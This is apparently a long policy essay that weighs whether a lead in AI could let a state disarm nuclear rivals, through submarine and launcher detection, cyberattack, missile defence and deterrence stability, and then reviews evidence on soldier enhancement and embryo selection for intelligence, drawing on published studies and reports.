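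The optimists seem right about a state that only wants to dominate. Few governments would accept losing two of their own cities to gain control of a foreign one. Damage limitation makes more sense to a government that expects a nuclear war anyway, because it is then choosing between losing some cities and losing more.

### Counterforce before advanced AI

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that attacks on an enemy's nuclear weapons, which strategists call counterforce, were already becoming easier without superintelligence. Countries have mainly protected their weapons by hardening them, for instance in concrete silos, or by hiding them. According to Lieber, much more accurate missiles have made hardening less effective, and a revolution in remote sensing has made weapons harder to hide.

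Accuracy could also make an attack less deadly to civilians. Govind Pimpale suggests in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that small, precise warheads might destroy an arsenal while killing tens of thousands of people instead of tens of millions. That would remove one of the reasons leaders have held back from attacking. But the lower figure depends on locating every target precisely, because an attacker who knew only roughly where a mobile launcher was would have to bombard the whole area.

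Critics of Lieber and Press dispute their claims about the vulnerability of submarines more than their claims about silos. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected that the two had given no technically valid reason to think American missile submarines were becoming vulnerable. The objection is important because those submarines alone could destroy any attacker.

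A leader in AI would have to disarm the arsenals its rivals have when it is ready to act, and these may be much larger than when it started planning. Lieber and Press wrote in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (2023) that China was on track to double its deliverable warheads within a few years, from about 350 to 700, and that the Pentagon projected at least 1,500 by 2035. Russia's force is larger than China's. The New START treaty, which ran until February 2026, allowed Russia and the United States 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each.

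### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar, so navies search for submarines mostly by listening. Only low-frequency sound travels far, the sea distorts it, and modern submarines make very little of it. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had noticed the other.

AI could help find submarines by combining faint signs that mean little separately, such as sounds, the disturbance a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field, and the wake a submarine can leave on the surface. Pimpale imagines a large constellation of radar satellites that look for wakes, and others that use lasers to see as far as 200 metres down. Underwater drones would then follow whatever the satellites found. He thinks all this has been possible but too expensive, and that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by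 the mid-2030s.

The lasers would need clear weather, and clouds cover about two-thirds of the Earth at any time. False alarms are another problem. Suppose the sensors scan 100 million square kilometres of ocean in squares of 100 square kilometres and give a false alarm in one square in 10,000. Each scan would then produce about 100 false alarms alongside perhaps ten real submarines. AI could discard many of the false alarms by checking which contacts move like submarines from one scan to the next, but it would still have to keep track of every real submarine until the attack.

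Navies would also respond, perhaps by jamming the sensors or playing recordings of submarines underwater. The Modern War Institute suggests using drones that imitate the sound of a missile submarine. Russia and China already tend to keep their submarines near home, where they can attack an enemy's sensors and drones. Fearon passes on a colleague's idea of putting missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where no foreign navy could follow, though a lake is also a much smaller area to search.

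Navies don't always respond in time. The United States became quite good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, partly because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviets were slow to adapt. Even then, the Americans never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal.

OpenAI's paper on international security shows why faster research could make such a lapse worse. In its scenario, undersea sensing advances ten times faster than it otherwise would, which is a problem for the Columbia class, the 12 missile submarines that the United States is now building. Before the last one entered service, sensing would be 50 years beyond the level otherwise expected at that submarine's retirement. OpenAI offers this as a thought experiment, and research on hiding submarines might speed up too. But a navy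 can add a new sensor to a network much faster than it can replace a submarine it expected to use for 40 years. Tom Stefanick, an analyst whom Winter-Levy cites, still expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks, which they hide under nets and bridges or in tunnels and move at night or under cloud. An attacker has to find all of them deep inside the enemy's territory and destroy them within minutes or hours.

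Finding mobile launchers suits AI better than finding submarines does. The United States probably already collects more satellite pictures and radio signals than its analysts can study, and China displays its launchers at parades, which gives a program plenty of images to learn from. Speed also matters, because the area where a launcher might be grows with the square of the time since anyone last saw it, so halving the delay cuts the area to a quarter. Horowitz adds that drones could watch launchers continuously.

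Many of the countermeasures are cheap. The physicist Thomas MacDonald, whose work Lalwani describes, suggests covering stretches of road with netting and building decoys that look and drive like launchers. In a crisis, the defender could also attack satellites to create gaps in the attacker's view. None of this requires advanced AI, so a country that is years behind in AI could still protect its missiles.

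Decoys mainly increase the number of weapons an attacker needs. If a country with 200 launchers added 800 convincing decoys, the attacker would need five times as many weapons to hit every possible target, but with that many it would have the same chance of destroying each real launcher as before. The decoys would defeat an attacker with a limited stock of warheads. They would do much less against one whose automated factories could supply a weapon for every target. This is one way an economic lead could turn into a nuclear one, though the defender could also keep building decoys and would see the attacker's stock growing.

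### Cutting off the order to retaliate

An attacker might stop anyone from firing a rival's missiles instead of destroying them. The American system for warning of an attack, making decisions and sending orders has well over 100 parts, including satellites, radars, bunkers and aircraft. Some countries' bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit, so locating them more precisely wouldn't help an attacker destroy them.

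Winter-Levy thinks cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to make a difference, and the hardest to assess. An AI very good at finding software flaws might blind the enemy's warning systems or block its launch orders. Goldstein and Salib, in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), note that nobody can hack the weapons directly because they are not on a network, but the systems that transmit launch orders may be easier to reach.

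The attacker would need to gain access to some of the world's best-protected networks and keep it unnoticed. Testing its software on the real network might look like the start of a war, so it would have to practise on a model of a system whose design is secret. The defender can also separate important computers from outside networks and use printed codes to check that orders are genuine. The effects of even a successful attack would probably be temporary, as Fearon points out, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications came back.

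Cutting leaders off from their nuclear forces might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions for the captain if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to allow retaliation even if its leaders could not order it. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass authority to local commanders and send launch orders by rocket. Experts disagree about exactly how it worked. Russia reportedly still has it. In 2022 North Korea announced that it would launch a nuclear strike automatically if an attack endangered its command system.

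Under arrangements like these, silencing the government would itself trigger retaliation. The attacker would have to know about every arrangement and disable them all at once.

### Shooting down the missiles that survive

A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time a defender has to detect it, predict its path and hit a warhead travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound. Missiles can also release light decoys, which are hard to tell from warheads in space because there is no air to slow the decoys more than the warheads.

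In 2025 the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to defend against a small attack, such as one from North Korea. They had hit their targets in just over half of tests. That year President Trump announced Golden Dome, a much larger system with interceptors in space, and said it would take about three years. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls that estimate generous and points out that even three years would give a rival time to build more warheads or sabotage the project. Winter-Levy mentions a system that could cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

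Aschenbrenner expects AI to improve missile defence in two ways. Better sensors and guidance would make each interceptor more effective, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He points to Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies reported stopping 99 per cent of about 300 drones and missiles. Those weapons were conventional, and many were slow. If a defence stopped 99 per cent of 300 nuclear warheads, about three would still get through.

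Missile defence looks much more effective after a first strike. Suppose each of the 200 launchers holds one missile with one warhead. If the country fired them all, a defence that stops 90 per cent of missiles would let about 20 through. But if a first strike had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, the same defence would raise the chance that nothing got through from 13 per cent to 82 per cent. So a rival has good reason to fear even a defence that could never stop its full arsenal.

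Pimpale argues from the relative cost of missiles and interceptors. In his example, an additional missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender always loses a spending race. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the other country had no comparable AI, the defender would win.

This leaves out the fact that most interceptors in orbit are over the wrong part of the Earth when a missile takes off. Suppose only one in 500 is within reach of a particular launch area. Stopping one more missile in a simultaneous launch from that area would then take 500 more interceptors. Even if a hundredfold price cut, far more than the tenfold saving Pimpale forecasts, brought them down to $100,000 each, they would cost $50 million, compared with $1 million for the missile. Interceptors on the ground avoid this problem but have to deal with decoys.

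A country could also deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean by itself. Fearon thinks a frightened state might smuggle small bombs into its enemy's territory in advance, and notes that governments have never managed to keep out drugs. In 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields. A nearly perfect missile shield would encourage this kind of planning.

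### When the attacker is faster than the defender

Most of these countermeasures take time to put in place. Winter-Levy says the outcome therefore depends on how fast AI progress becomes a usable military advantage and how fast threatened states adapt. If the states adapt more slowly, there may be a period when they can't rely on their arsenals.

Rivals would see some preparations years ahead, because nobody could secretly fill the oceans with sensors or put 50,000 interceptors into orbit. But a program that found missile launchers in pictures a country already had would leave no visible trace. In 1949 American aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive dust. Modern War Institute notes that a superintelligence would probably produce no comparable signal. The most dangerous breakthrough may be in analysing data, because the defender might not know it had to respond.

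Aschenbrenner also proposes outpacing any defender with millions or billions of stealthy, mouse-sized drones, which could enter the enemy's territory, find its nuclear weapons and sabotage them. Drones that small can't carry much energy, and they couldn't easily reach submarines at sea. If the enemy caught one, it might discover the whole operation. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, suggests that such methods could leave dozens of warheads ready to fire.

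He adds that a superintelligence might invent something nobody has thought of, such as a way to deactivate nuclear weapons from a distance. Fearon replies that the debate becomes pointless if one side can assume AI has any power that doesn't break the laws of physics. He suggests some limits that should apply to any intelligence, such as being unable to know which plan a general will choose by tossing a coin in private.

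This is a good argument against treating success as certain, but it doesn't show that success is impossible. Fearon's point about testing is about what an attacker could know beforehand, and an attack might work even if nobody had good reason to expect it to. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were. A president today surely wouldn't, but one who had relied on a superintelligence for two years and never known it to be wrong might.

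A state that was seven months ahead at today's pace of progress could not realistically disarm Russia, and probably could not disarm China either. Aschenbrenner's case depends on the leader making decades of military progress within a few years and building the resulting systems before its rivals can disperse their weapons or add new ones. If all of that happened, Cold War examples would be of little use in predicting who would win.

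### Why doubt could be dangerous anyway

Fear of a disarming strike can cause harm even if such a strike is impossible. The political scientist Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. A government that thinks it may soon lose its deterrent has reason to act before that happens.

A threatened rival would probably begin by making its weapons easier to use. *Against racing to AGI* describes how fear of a disarming strike pushes nuclear powers towards hair-trigger alert, where they have to take ambiguous warnings seriously. A government might decide to launch its missiles as soon as its sensors reported an attack, or give more officers the authority to fire. Goldstein and Salib imagine systems that launch automatically unless someone regularly sends a coded message to stop them. *Out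 of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who proposed in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI.

Each of these makes a surprise attack less attractive but an accidental war more likely. If the yearly chance of a mistaken launch rose from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the chance of at least one over 30 years would rise from about 3 per cent to 26 per cent.

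The Soviet Union came close to such mistakes in 1983. In September its warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the warning to be false. Meanwhile, a computer program called VRYAN, which was meant to protect the country from surprise, was estimating the risk of an American first strike. *Out of the Loop Again* connects bias in this program to the scare in November, when Moscow put some nuclear forces on higher readiness during a NATO exercise.

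Horowitz expects states to take fewer risks with AI the more confident they are that their weapons would survive. What countries have done so far fits this. The United States has promised to keep a human involved in every critical nuclear decision, and in 2024 it agreed with China that people should control the use of nuclear weapons. Russia, which worries more about American missile defence, has Perimeter, a semi-automatic nuclear launch system, and Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Three countries are too few to prove the link. A state that leads in AI might also want its rivals to be confident in their weapons, since a frightened enemy is more likely to fire by mistake.

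Uncertainty could also make an attack less likely. The Modern War Institute notes that if AI makes deception much better, doubt about the nuclear balance may weaken the incentive to strike first, though it may also lead to an arms race and more aggressive spying. An attacker's doubts would do little to reassure a government that already suspected its submarines could be detected.

### Going around nuclear weapons

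A country that led in AI but couldn't disarm its rivals might try to get what it wanted without giving them reason to use their nuclear weapons. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the rest depend on their own conventional forces or on a nuclear ally's promise to defend them. Goldstein and Salib think a country with much better AI could win proxy wars almost at will, since nuclear powers don't normally use or threaten to use their nuclear weapons over such conflicts. They doubt, for example, that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

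The leader could also advance in small steps, none of them worth a nuclear war. It might cut a rival off from trade, win over its allies one by one and disrupt its computers whenever it resisted. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker country can outbid the stronger one if it cares more about what is at stake. Its nuclear weapons therefore protect its territory and government well, but they protect a distant ally or a share of a foreign market much less.

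Attempts to coerce nuclear-armed states without disarming them have a poor record. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet this gives the United States limited influence over anything Russia considers vital. Winter-Levy puts the combined economic advantage of the United States and South Korea over North Korea at about 1,000 to one, and they have not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons. Even a state leading in AI that outgrew the rest of the world would struggle to gain a larger economic advantage.

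AI might do better by changing who controls the weapons. If it helped a foreign power blackmail a country's leaders or bring a friendly group to power, the arsenal would survive but would no longer protect the country's independence. Fearon thinks AI is more likely to spread distrust than to make a whole population believe whatever its owner wants, but he admits he doesn't know what would be possible if it could brainwash leaders. Blackmail or a coup would require far less than controlling what a whole population believes, since only a few people in each country can order a nuclear launch.

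Countries without nuclear weapons would have a strong reason to build them if they saw the leader taking over their neighbours. Japan and South Korea have the industry to do so fairly quickly. The leader might be able to destroy a new programme with conventional weapons before it produced a bomb, but every country that succeeded would add another arsenal that the leader could not safely attack.

Goldstein and Salib conclude that if deterrence holds, a United States that lost the AI race could no longer police the world but could still defend its own territory. The leading state would then dominate most countries, but a few nuclear powers would hold out. Protected by their nuclear weapons, they could continue to develop their own AI, and the leading state would have no safe way to stop them.

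## Enhancing soldiers and officers

A state that led in AI would still need people to supervise its machines, plan its campaigns and decide when to fight, and it might also try to improve their abilities. *Augmentation Nation* (Davis, Dajee and Bhayana, 2025) distinguishes optimisation, which brings people closer to the limit of their natural ability, from enhancement, which takes them beyond it. Most of what researchers have measured in healthy adults is optimisation, often keeping tired people closer to their normal level.

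### Drugs

Soldiers have long taken stimulants in battle, as the Arms Control Association's *Human Augmentation and Nuclear Risk* points out. Amphetamine makes nerve cells release more dopamine and noradrenaline, which keep people alert. Modafinil, a newer drug for sleep disorders, probably works mainly by slowing the removal of dopamine. In the Second World War, German troops took methamphetamine and British troops took amphetamine, so neither side alone had the benefit.

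The best results come from people who have gone without sleep. In a study published in 2004, John Caldwell and colleagues kept ten American F-117 pilots awake for 37 hours and tested them in a flight simulator with and without the drug modafinil. Their flying accuracy worsened by more than 80 per cent without the drug and by about 27 per cent with it.

Rested people gain much less. Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled the controlled trials in 2020 and found that modafinil improved healthy adults' scores on mental tests by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from 50th to about 45th place in a group of 100. They found no clear benefit from amphetamine. In a 2017 trial with 39 chess players, modafinil made players think longer about their moves and lose more games by running out of time. Canadian defence researchers found in 1997 that sleep-deprived people on modafinil tended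 to overestimate how well they were doing, a worrying side effect in a commander.

The US Air Force has allowed pilots to take dextroamphetamine or modafinil on some long missions. In 2002 an American pilot who had taken dextroamphetamine mistakenly bombed Canadian troops in Afghanistan, killing four. His lawyers blamed the drug, but the Air Force rejected that explanation. *Moving at WARP Speed Toward Developing the Cyborg Soldier*, from the US National Defense University, describes a possible next step, in which sensors on a soldier's body would trigger doses automatically. The designers intend the system for medical protection, but it could also give drugs that improve performance.

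### Brain stimulation

In transcranial direct current stimulation, electrodes on the scalp pass a current of one or two milliamps through the head, which slightly changes how readily brain cells fire. Transcranial magnetic stimulation uses a magnetic coil and can directly cause the cells to fire.

Vincent Clark and colleagues tested direct-current brain stimulation in 2012 with money from DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for long-range research. Volunteers learned to spot hidden threats, such as bombs, in pictures. An hour after training, those who had received the full current had improved about twice as much as those given a twentieth of it. In a US Air Force study of 30 people who stayed awake overnight, stimulation kept attention up for longer than caffeine did.

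Small studies like these often fail to hold up. In 2015, Jared Horvath and colleagues pooled the research on single sessions in healthy people and found no reliable effect on any mental ability they examined. Other researchers disputed how they combined the studies, but an effect large enough to matter in a war should be easier to find. Military use has gone little further than trials, such as one of a commercial headset by American Navy special forces in 2017.

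### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface records electrical activity in the brain, and software learns which patterns go with which intended movements or words. Electrodes inside the brain pick up a much clearer signal than electrodes on the scalp, but they require surgery. Some devices can also send signals into the brain, though far more crudely than they record them.

The most impressive results come from a few paralysed patients, not from controlled trials in healthy people. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues described a man with motor neurone disease whose speech had become very hard to understand. An implant turned his attempts to speak into text at about 32 words a minute, compared with roughly 160 in ordinary conversation, and about 97 per cent of the words were correct. The first patient with an implant from the American company Neuralink could move a cursor at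 up to 8 bits per second, by the company's own measurement, which was slower than its engineers were with a mouse.

These devices greatly help people who can't move, but it is much less clear what a healthy soldier would gain. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that people typing, talking or playing video games express only about 10 bits of information per second, although their senses take in vastly more. If the limit is how fast people think, an implant that bypasses the fingers would free a drone operator's hands and save a fraction of a second, but it wouldn't let the operator command ten times as many drones.

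Military work is still experimental. *Plagues, Cyborgs, and Supersoldiers*, a RAND study (Matthews, Lee and colleagues, 2024), describes Australian research in which a soldier steered a four-legged robot with a sensor worn behind the ear. The study considers it unclear whether brain-computer interfaces will help under realistic field conditions, and warns that an enemy who hacked a device that can write to the brain might fill a commander with fear or confusion.

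### Exoskeletons

An exoskeleton is a frame or suit that carries some of a soldier's load or adds force at the joints. The frame adds weight and can interfere with a natural stride. In 2010 Karen Gregorczyk and colleagues had nine American soldiers walk on a treadmill with loads of 20 to 55 kilograms. Wearing an early exoskeleton raised the soldiers' oxygen use per kilogram of body weight by 60 per cent.

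Lighter designs have done better. DARPA's Warrior Web programme paid for a soft suit that pulls on the legs with motorised cables. In a 2016 test with seven people carrying loads, the suit cut the energy they used to walk by about 7 per cent compared with wearing it switched off.

American special forces began work on a full armoured suit, nicknamed Iron Man, in 2013 and abandoned it in 2019. According to Small Wars Journal's *Forging the Future Soldier* (2026), the main problems were power and fitting the parts together. The US Army now hopes to have a working suit by 2040. China has reportedly tested exoskeletons for carrying supplies in the Himalayas. Armies can also use drones or wheeled robots to carry supplies, which avoids having to fit equipment to each soldier's body.

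### Gene therapy for adults

Gene therapy can change some of an adult's cells without affecting the person's children. Doctors either use a harmless virus to carry a new gene into the cells or edit the genes already there with a tool such as CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen place.

No controlled study has shown that altering a healthy person's genes makes them stronger, cleverer or more resilient. The nearest evidence comes from patients. In 2015 Jerry Mendell and colleagues reported a trial in which they injected six men with muscle-wasting disease with a gene that promotes muscle growth. Four of the six could then walk further in six minutes, but the trial had no placebo group. Matthews and colleagues note that doctors have only recently become able to cure diseases caused by a single gene, such as sickle cell anaemia. Before receiving the approved CRISPR treatment for that disease, patients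 need chemotherapy to clear out their bone marrow. Someone who is very sick may accept that, but an army is unlikely to do it to fit young soldiers unless it is desperate.

Traits such as intelligence and endurance depend on many genes, and each gene can do several things. Christophe Galichet, a geneticist quoted in Snopes' *Is China Genetically Engineering 'Super Soldiers'?* (2021), warned that a genetic change giving someone bigger muscles might also cause cancer years later. Matthews and colleagues think genetic enhancement of soldiers is unlikely before about 2029.

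### Is China building super-soldiers?

The claim that China is building enhanced soldiers draws on Chinese sources, many of which Elsa Kania and Wilson VornDick collected in Defense One's *Weaponizing Biotech* (2019). In 2015 He Fuchu, who then led China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences, called biotechnology the new "strategic commanding heights" of defence. The 2017 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from China's National Defense University, added a section on biology as a field of military struggle.

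Wortzel (2022), in *Chinese Expectations for Biotechnology And Cognitive Enhancement in Future Warfare*, ranks that textbook as the most authoritative account of Chinese strategy available. But the passages he and Kania and VornDick quote from it are about biological weapons, including ones aimed at particular ethnic groups, not better soldiers. Zhang Shibo, a retired general, however, suggested in a 2017 book that genetic engineering or links between people and machines could improve soldiers' performance.

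The most specific text is a 2016 doctoral dissertation written at the Academy of Military Medical Sciences. It names CRISPR as one of three main technologies that might make troops more effective, but its supporting research examined modafinil and magnetic stimulation.

Chinese officers also write about joining human and machine intelligence. Kania (2020), in *Minds at War*, quotes Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who expected "human-machine hybrid intelligence" to become the highest form of intelligence. This interest may come partly from doubts about the army's own officers. Wortzel cites a Chinese military phrase, the "five incapables", for failings such as being unable to judge a battlefield situation or cope with the unexpected.

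Since 2016, China's Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, has also funded projects on military brain science and human performance enhancement. Kania describes a team at a military university that has worked on brain-computer interfaces for more than 20 years and can steer a robot or a vehicle with signals from the scalp. Another military institute has put implants in monkeys. Many Chinese CRISPR trials take place at the main military hospital, but some of these test cancer treatments, and those aren't evidence of a super-soldier programme.

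In December 2020 John Ratcliffe, then the US director of national intelligence, went further in the *Wall Street Journal*. He wrote that American intelligence showed China had tested people in its armed forces "in hope of developing soldiers with biologically enhanced capabilities". He gave no evidence or details, and China called his allegations a "miscellany of lies". Ratcliffe's sentence doesn't mention genes, and it could describe a trial of modafinil on Chinese soldiers, like those the US Air Force has run on its own pilots.

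Others added gene editing to Ratcliffe's claim. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, NBC speculated about CRISPR, citing a 2019 paper by Kania and VornDick, two American experts on China. Futurism then reported that Ratcliffe had accused China of using CRISPR on its troops. Kania and VornDick had attributed the view that CRISPR could make troops more effective to a doctoral researcher's dissertation, but by July 2026 Small Wars Journal was attributing it to "Chinese military leaders".

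The claim reached an official report in April 2025, when the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) published *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*. Congress had asked the commission for advice on keeping America's lead in biotechnology. The report's executive summary says that drone warfare would seem quaint if the United States faced genetically enhanced Chinese super-soldiers with "fused human and artificial intelligence". The sentence is conditional and cites no evidence. BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* dropped the condition and described the report as portraying China as determined to try to create such soldiers.

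Just before that sentence, the commissioners wrote that China plans to use "biotechnology-powered troops" and calls this "intelligent warfare". This is misleading. Wortzel explains that the Chinese military uses the similar word "intelligentization" for analysing and automating operations with information systems. In Kania's account, biology has a part in these plans, but AI is central.

NSCEB reviewed classified material, so the commissioners may have seen evidence they couldn't print. But nobody has publicly shown a genetically enhanced Chinese soldier, or even a trial meant to produce one. People most often cite the case of He Jiankui, who edited the genes of twin girls before birth to protect them from HIV. He was trying to prevent a disease, not enhance soldiers, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. Davis and colleagues treat the affair as a sign of how far China will go, and think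 the country could lead the world in biological enhancement and its military uses by 2030.

A Pentagon study group was more sceptical of this kind of evidence. *Cyborg Soldier 2050* (Emanuel, Walper and colleagues, 2019) reports that many members believed rivals were more willing to experiment on people, but that this belief rested on anecdotes about individual scientists. Nobody had checked actual attitudes in the rival countries towards such technology.

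China could be hiding a programme, and the lack of public evidence does little to rule that out. A secret laboratory could speed up some experiments by ignoring consent and safety rules, but, like an open one, it would still have to find genetic changes that make a healthy adult better at fighting. China is probably studying how to improve its soldiers, as the United States is, but it is speculation to conclude from this that it is creating genetically enhanced troops.

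### Western plans

Anyone who read American documents as Americans have read Chinese ones could tell an equally alarming story. Emanuel and colleagues wrote *Cyborg Soldier 2050* for the US Department of Defense. They thought four technologies feasible by 2050:

- artificial eyes that see beyond visible light;
- light-emitting threads under the skin that control the muscles;
- improved hearing, with built-in communication;
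- brain implants that send data both ways.

The muscle system might even take over a novice's limbs to perform an expert's task. The study group considered only the brain implants revolutionary. It expected specialists such as special forces and drone operators to be using them by 2030, which now looks too early. DARPA's N3 programme, announced in 2018, set out to build interfaces that avoid the surgery, so that healthy troops could use them to control drones or defend computer networks.

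The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human Augmentation* (2021), written with German defence ministry planners, is more cautious. It rates genetic modification and brain interfaces as potentially transformative but immature. It finds that armies know surprisingly little about how sleep, food and water affect performance, and that getting these right for each person could bring large gains at low cost. It also predicts that whoever best combines people and machines will win future wars. The campaign group Drone Wars called the study disturbing in *MoD report urges embrace of human augmentation to fully exploit drones* (2021).

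Matthews and colleagues compared the two countries' patent applications. The United States was three to five years ahead in many of the categories they checked, but China had overtaken it in wearable electrodes and brain-signal analysis. They acknowledge that a patent application doesn't show that a device works, let alone that it would help an army.

Western governments publicly set some limits. In December 2020, a French military ethics committee approved research on enhanced soldiers but opposed changes that would weaken their free will or their control over the use of force. Such rules might slow Western armies down, which worries Davis and colleagues, though they also blame America's lack of a single strategy.

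### What enhancement could change in a war

Even if enhancement improved every soldier, it would have a modest effect on the balance of forces. Under Lanchester's square law, making each soldier 10 per cent more effective is worth about as much as having 5 per cent more soldiers. If machines did 80 per cent of the fighting, a 10 per cent improvement in the people who did the rest would add only about 2 per cent to the force's overall effectiveness. A state could easily gain more by buying extra drones.

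Enhancement might matter more if people became the slowest part of an automated force. Suppose it takes ten minutes to find a target, approve an attack and carry it out, and a person's decision takes two of them. Doubling the person's speed would save one minute, or 10 per cent of the total. If AI cut everything else from eight minutes to one, that same minute would be a third of the total. This is the best argument for enhancing officers, and an army would need to treat only a few hundred of them.

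No drug or device has been shown to double the speed at which officers make good military decisions. An implant could send an officer's order sooner, but the officer would still have to work out what to order. A government that needed faster decisions could also avoid the human delay by letting a machine decide, though it would then have to trust the machine. Enhanced officers would therefore be most useful to a state that had very fast weapons but still required human approval.

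The gains that exist today are also easy to copy. Modafinil is a cheap generic drug that any army can buy. It helps most when people have to go without sleep, such as on a long bomber flight where no other crew can take over. Drone operators at a base can work in shifts, so as more of the fighting moves to remotely controlled machines, fewer people will need a drug to stay awake.

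## Enhancing future generations, and whether enhancement adds to an AI lead

A state could also try to raise the abilities of future generations. Most writers on this subject discuss intelligence as IQ tests measure it. Test designers set the average score at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. IQ predicts success at school and work moderately well, but it doesn't measure honesty, courage or political judgement, which a state also needs in its officials.

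Clinics already sell embryo selection, in which parents choose among embryos based on their genes. Companies are experimenting with embryo editing, which changes an embryo's genes. Nobody can yet do iterated embryo selection, which would breed several generations of embryos in a laboratory before any child was born.

### Choosing among embryos

During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a woman takes hormones so that many eggs ripen at once. A clinic collects and fertilises the eggs, then grows the embryos for several days. It then removes a few cells from each embryo, and a laboratory reads their DNA. Clinics have long used such tests to avoid severe diseases caused by a single gene.

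Thousands of genetic variants influence intelligence, each very slightly. Companies therefore calculate a polygenic score for each embryo, which predicts a trait by adding up the estimated effects of many variants. The clinic then transfers the highest-scoring embryo to the womb. The parents could have had the same child without selection, but selection raises the chance that their child will have the chosen trait.

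Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much embryo selection could raise IQ, assuming that the genetic potential of one couple's embryos varies with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. On average, the best of ten embryos lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing it with a perfect predictor would gain 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. A predictor that correlated 0.3 with genetic potential would yield 0.3 times as much, about 3.5 points.

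Each extra embryo adds less to the expected gain. With a perfect predictor, selecting the best of two embryos gains about 4 IQ points, the best of 100 about 19, and the best of 1,000 about 24. Improving the predictor's accuracy matters more than adding embryos, since doubling its correlation with IQ doubles the gain.

Advertisers can make the gain from selection sound twice as large by comparing the best embryo with the worst. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) notes that the gap between the top and bottom of ten embryos could be 23 points in Shulman and Bostrom's estimate. But parents who didn't select would get an average embryo.

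### How well the scores work

A polygenic score predicts differences between strangers much better than differences between siblings. Researchers usually build scores by comparing unrelated people, so a score partly reflects ancestry and the homes parents provide. Embryos from the same couple share both. *Genetic associations between non-cognitive skills and academic achievement over development* (2024) found that a cognitive score's effect on school results fell by more than a third when the researchers compared siblings.

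One formula makes it possible to compare the various claims:

gain = 15 × i × √(R²/2)

Here i is the number of standard deviations by which the best embryo's score exceeds the average. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. R² is the share of the variation in intelligence that the score explains, ideally excluding any part due to family background. The formula halves R² because siblings have only about half as much genetic variation among them as the population does.

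Karavani and colleagues made the first careful estimate using real polygenic scores, in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019). They simulated embryos from real people's genomes and found that choosing the best of five would gain about 2.5 IQ points. They also checked scores for height in large families. The child with the highest score grew up to be the tallest in only a quarter of the families, according to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*.

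Academic scores have since improved, though not by much for this purpose. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'* (2025) reports a score that explains 12 per cent of the variation in general mental ability at age 25. That figure comes from comparing people from different families. If the score's effect also fell by a third between siblings, it would explain about 5 per cent of the variation, and selecting from ten embryos would gain nearly 4 points.

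The company Nucleus Genomics claims much more, advertising a gain of 14 IQ points in September 2026. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) traces that figure to the gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Nucleus's own paper puts the gain over an average embryo at about 7 points. The company says its score explained about 19 per cent of the variation in underlying ability in its tests on siblings. A week before the launch, an American advertising watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately identify the smartest embryo, and Nucleus said it would appeal.

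The blog post *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* argues that such gains are close to the limit. It uses 14 per cent as the most variation within families that any score of this kind could explain, which would allow a gain of about 6 IQ points from selecting among ten embryos. That is less than the average difference of about 8 points between one person's results on two IQ tests taken a month apart. Gwern's earlier *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* put the ceiling at 9 points, using an estimate that common genetic variants explain a third of the variation.

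| Share of variation explained | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9%: academic score cited in *Science fictions* | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| 14%: ceiling in *Science fictions* | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| 19%: Nucleus's claim | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| 33%: ceiling in Gwern | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| 50%: perfect predictor in Shulman and Bostrom | 8.7 | 11.5 |

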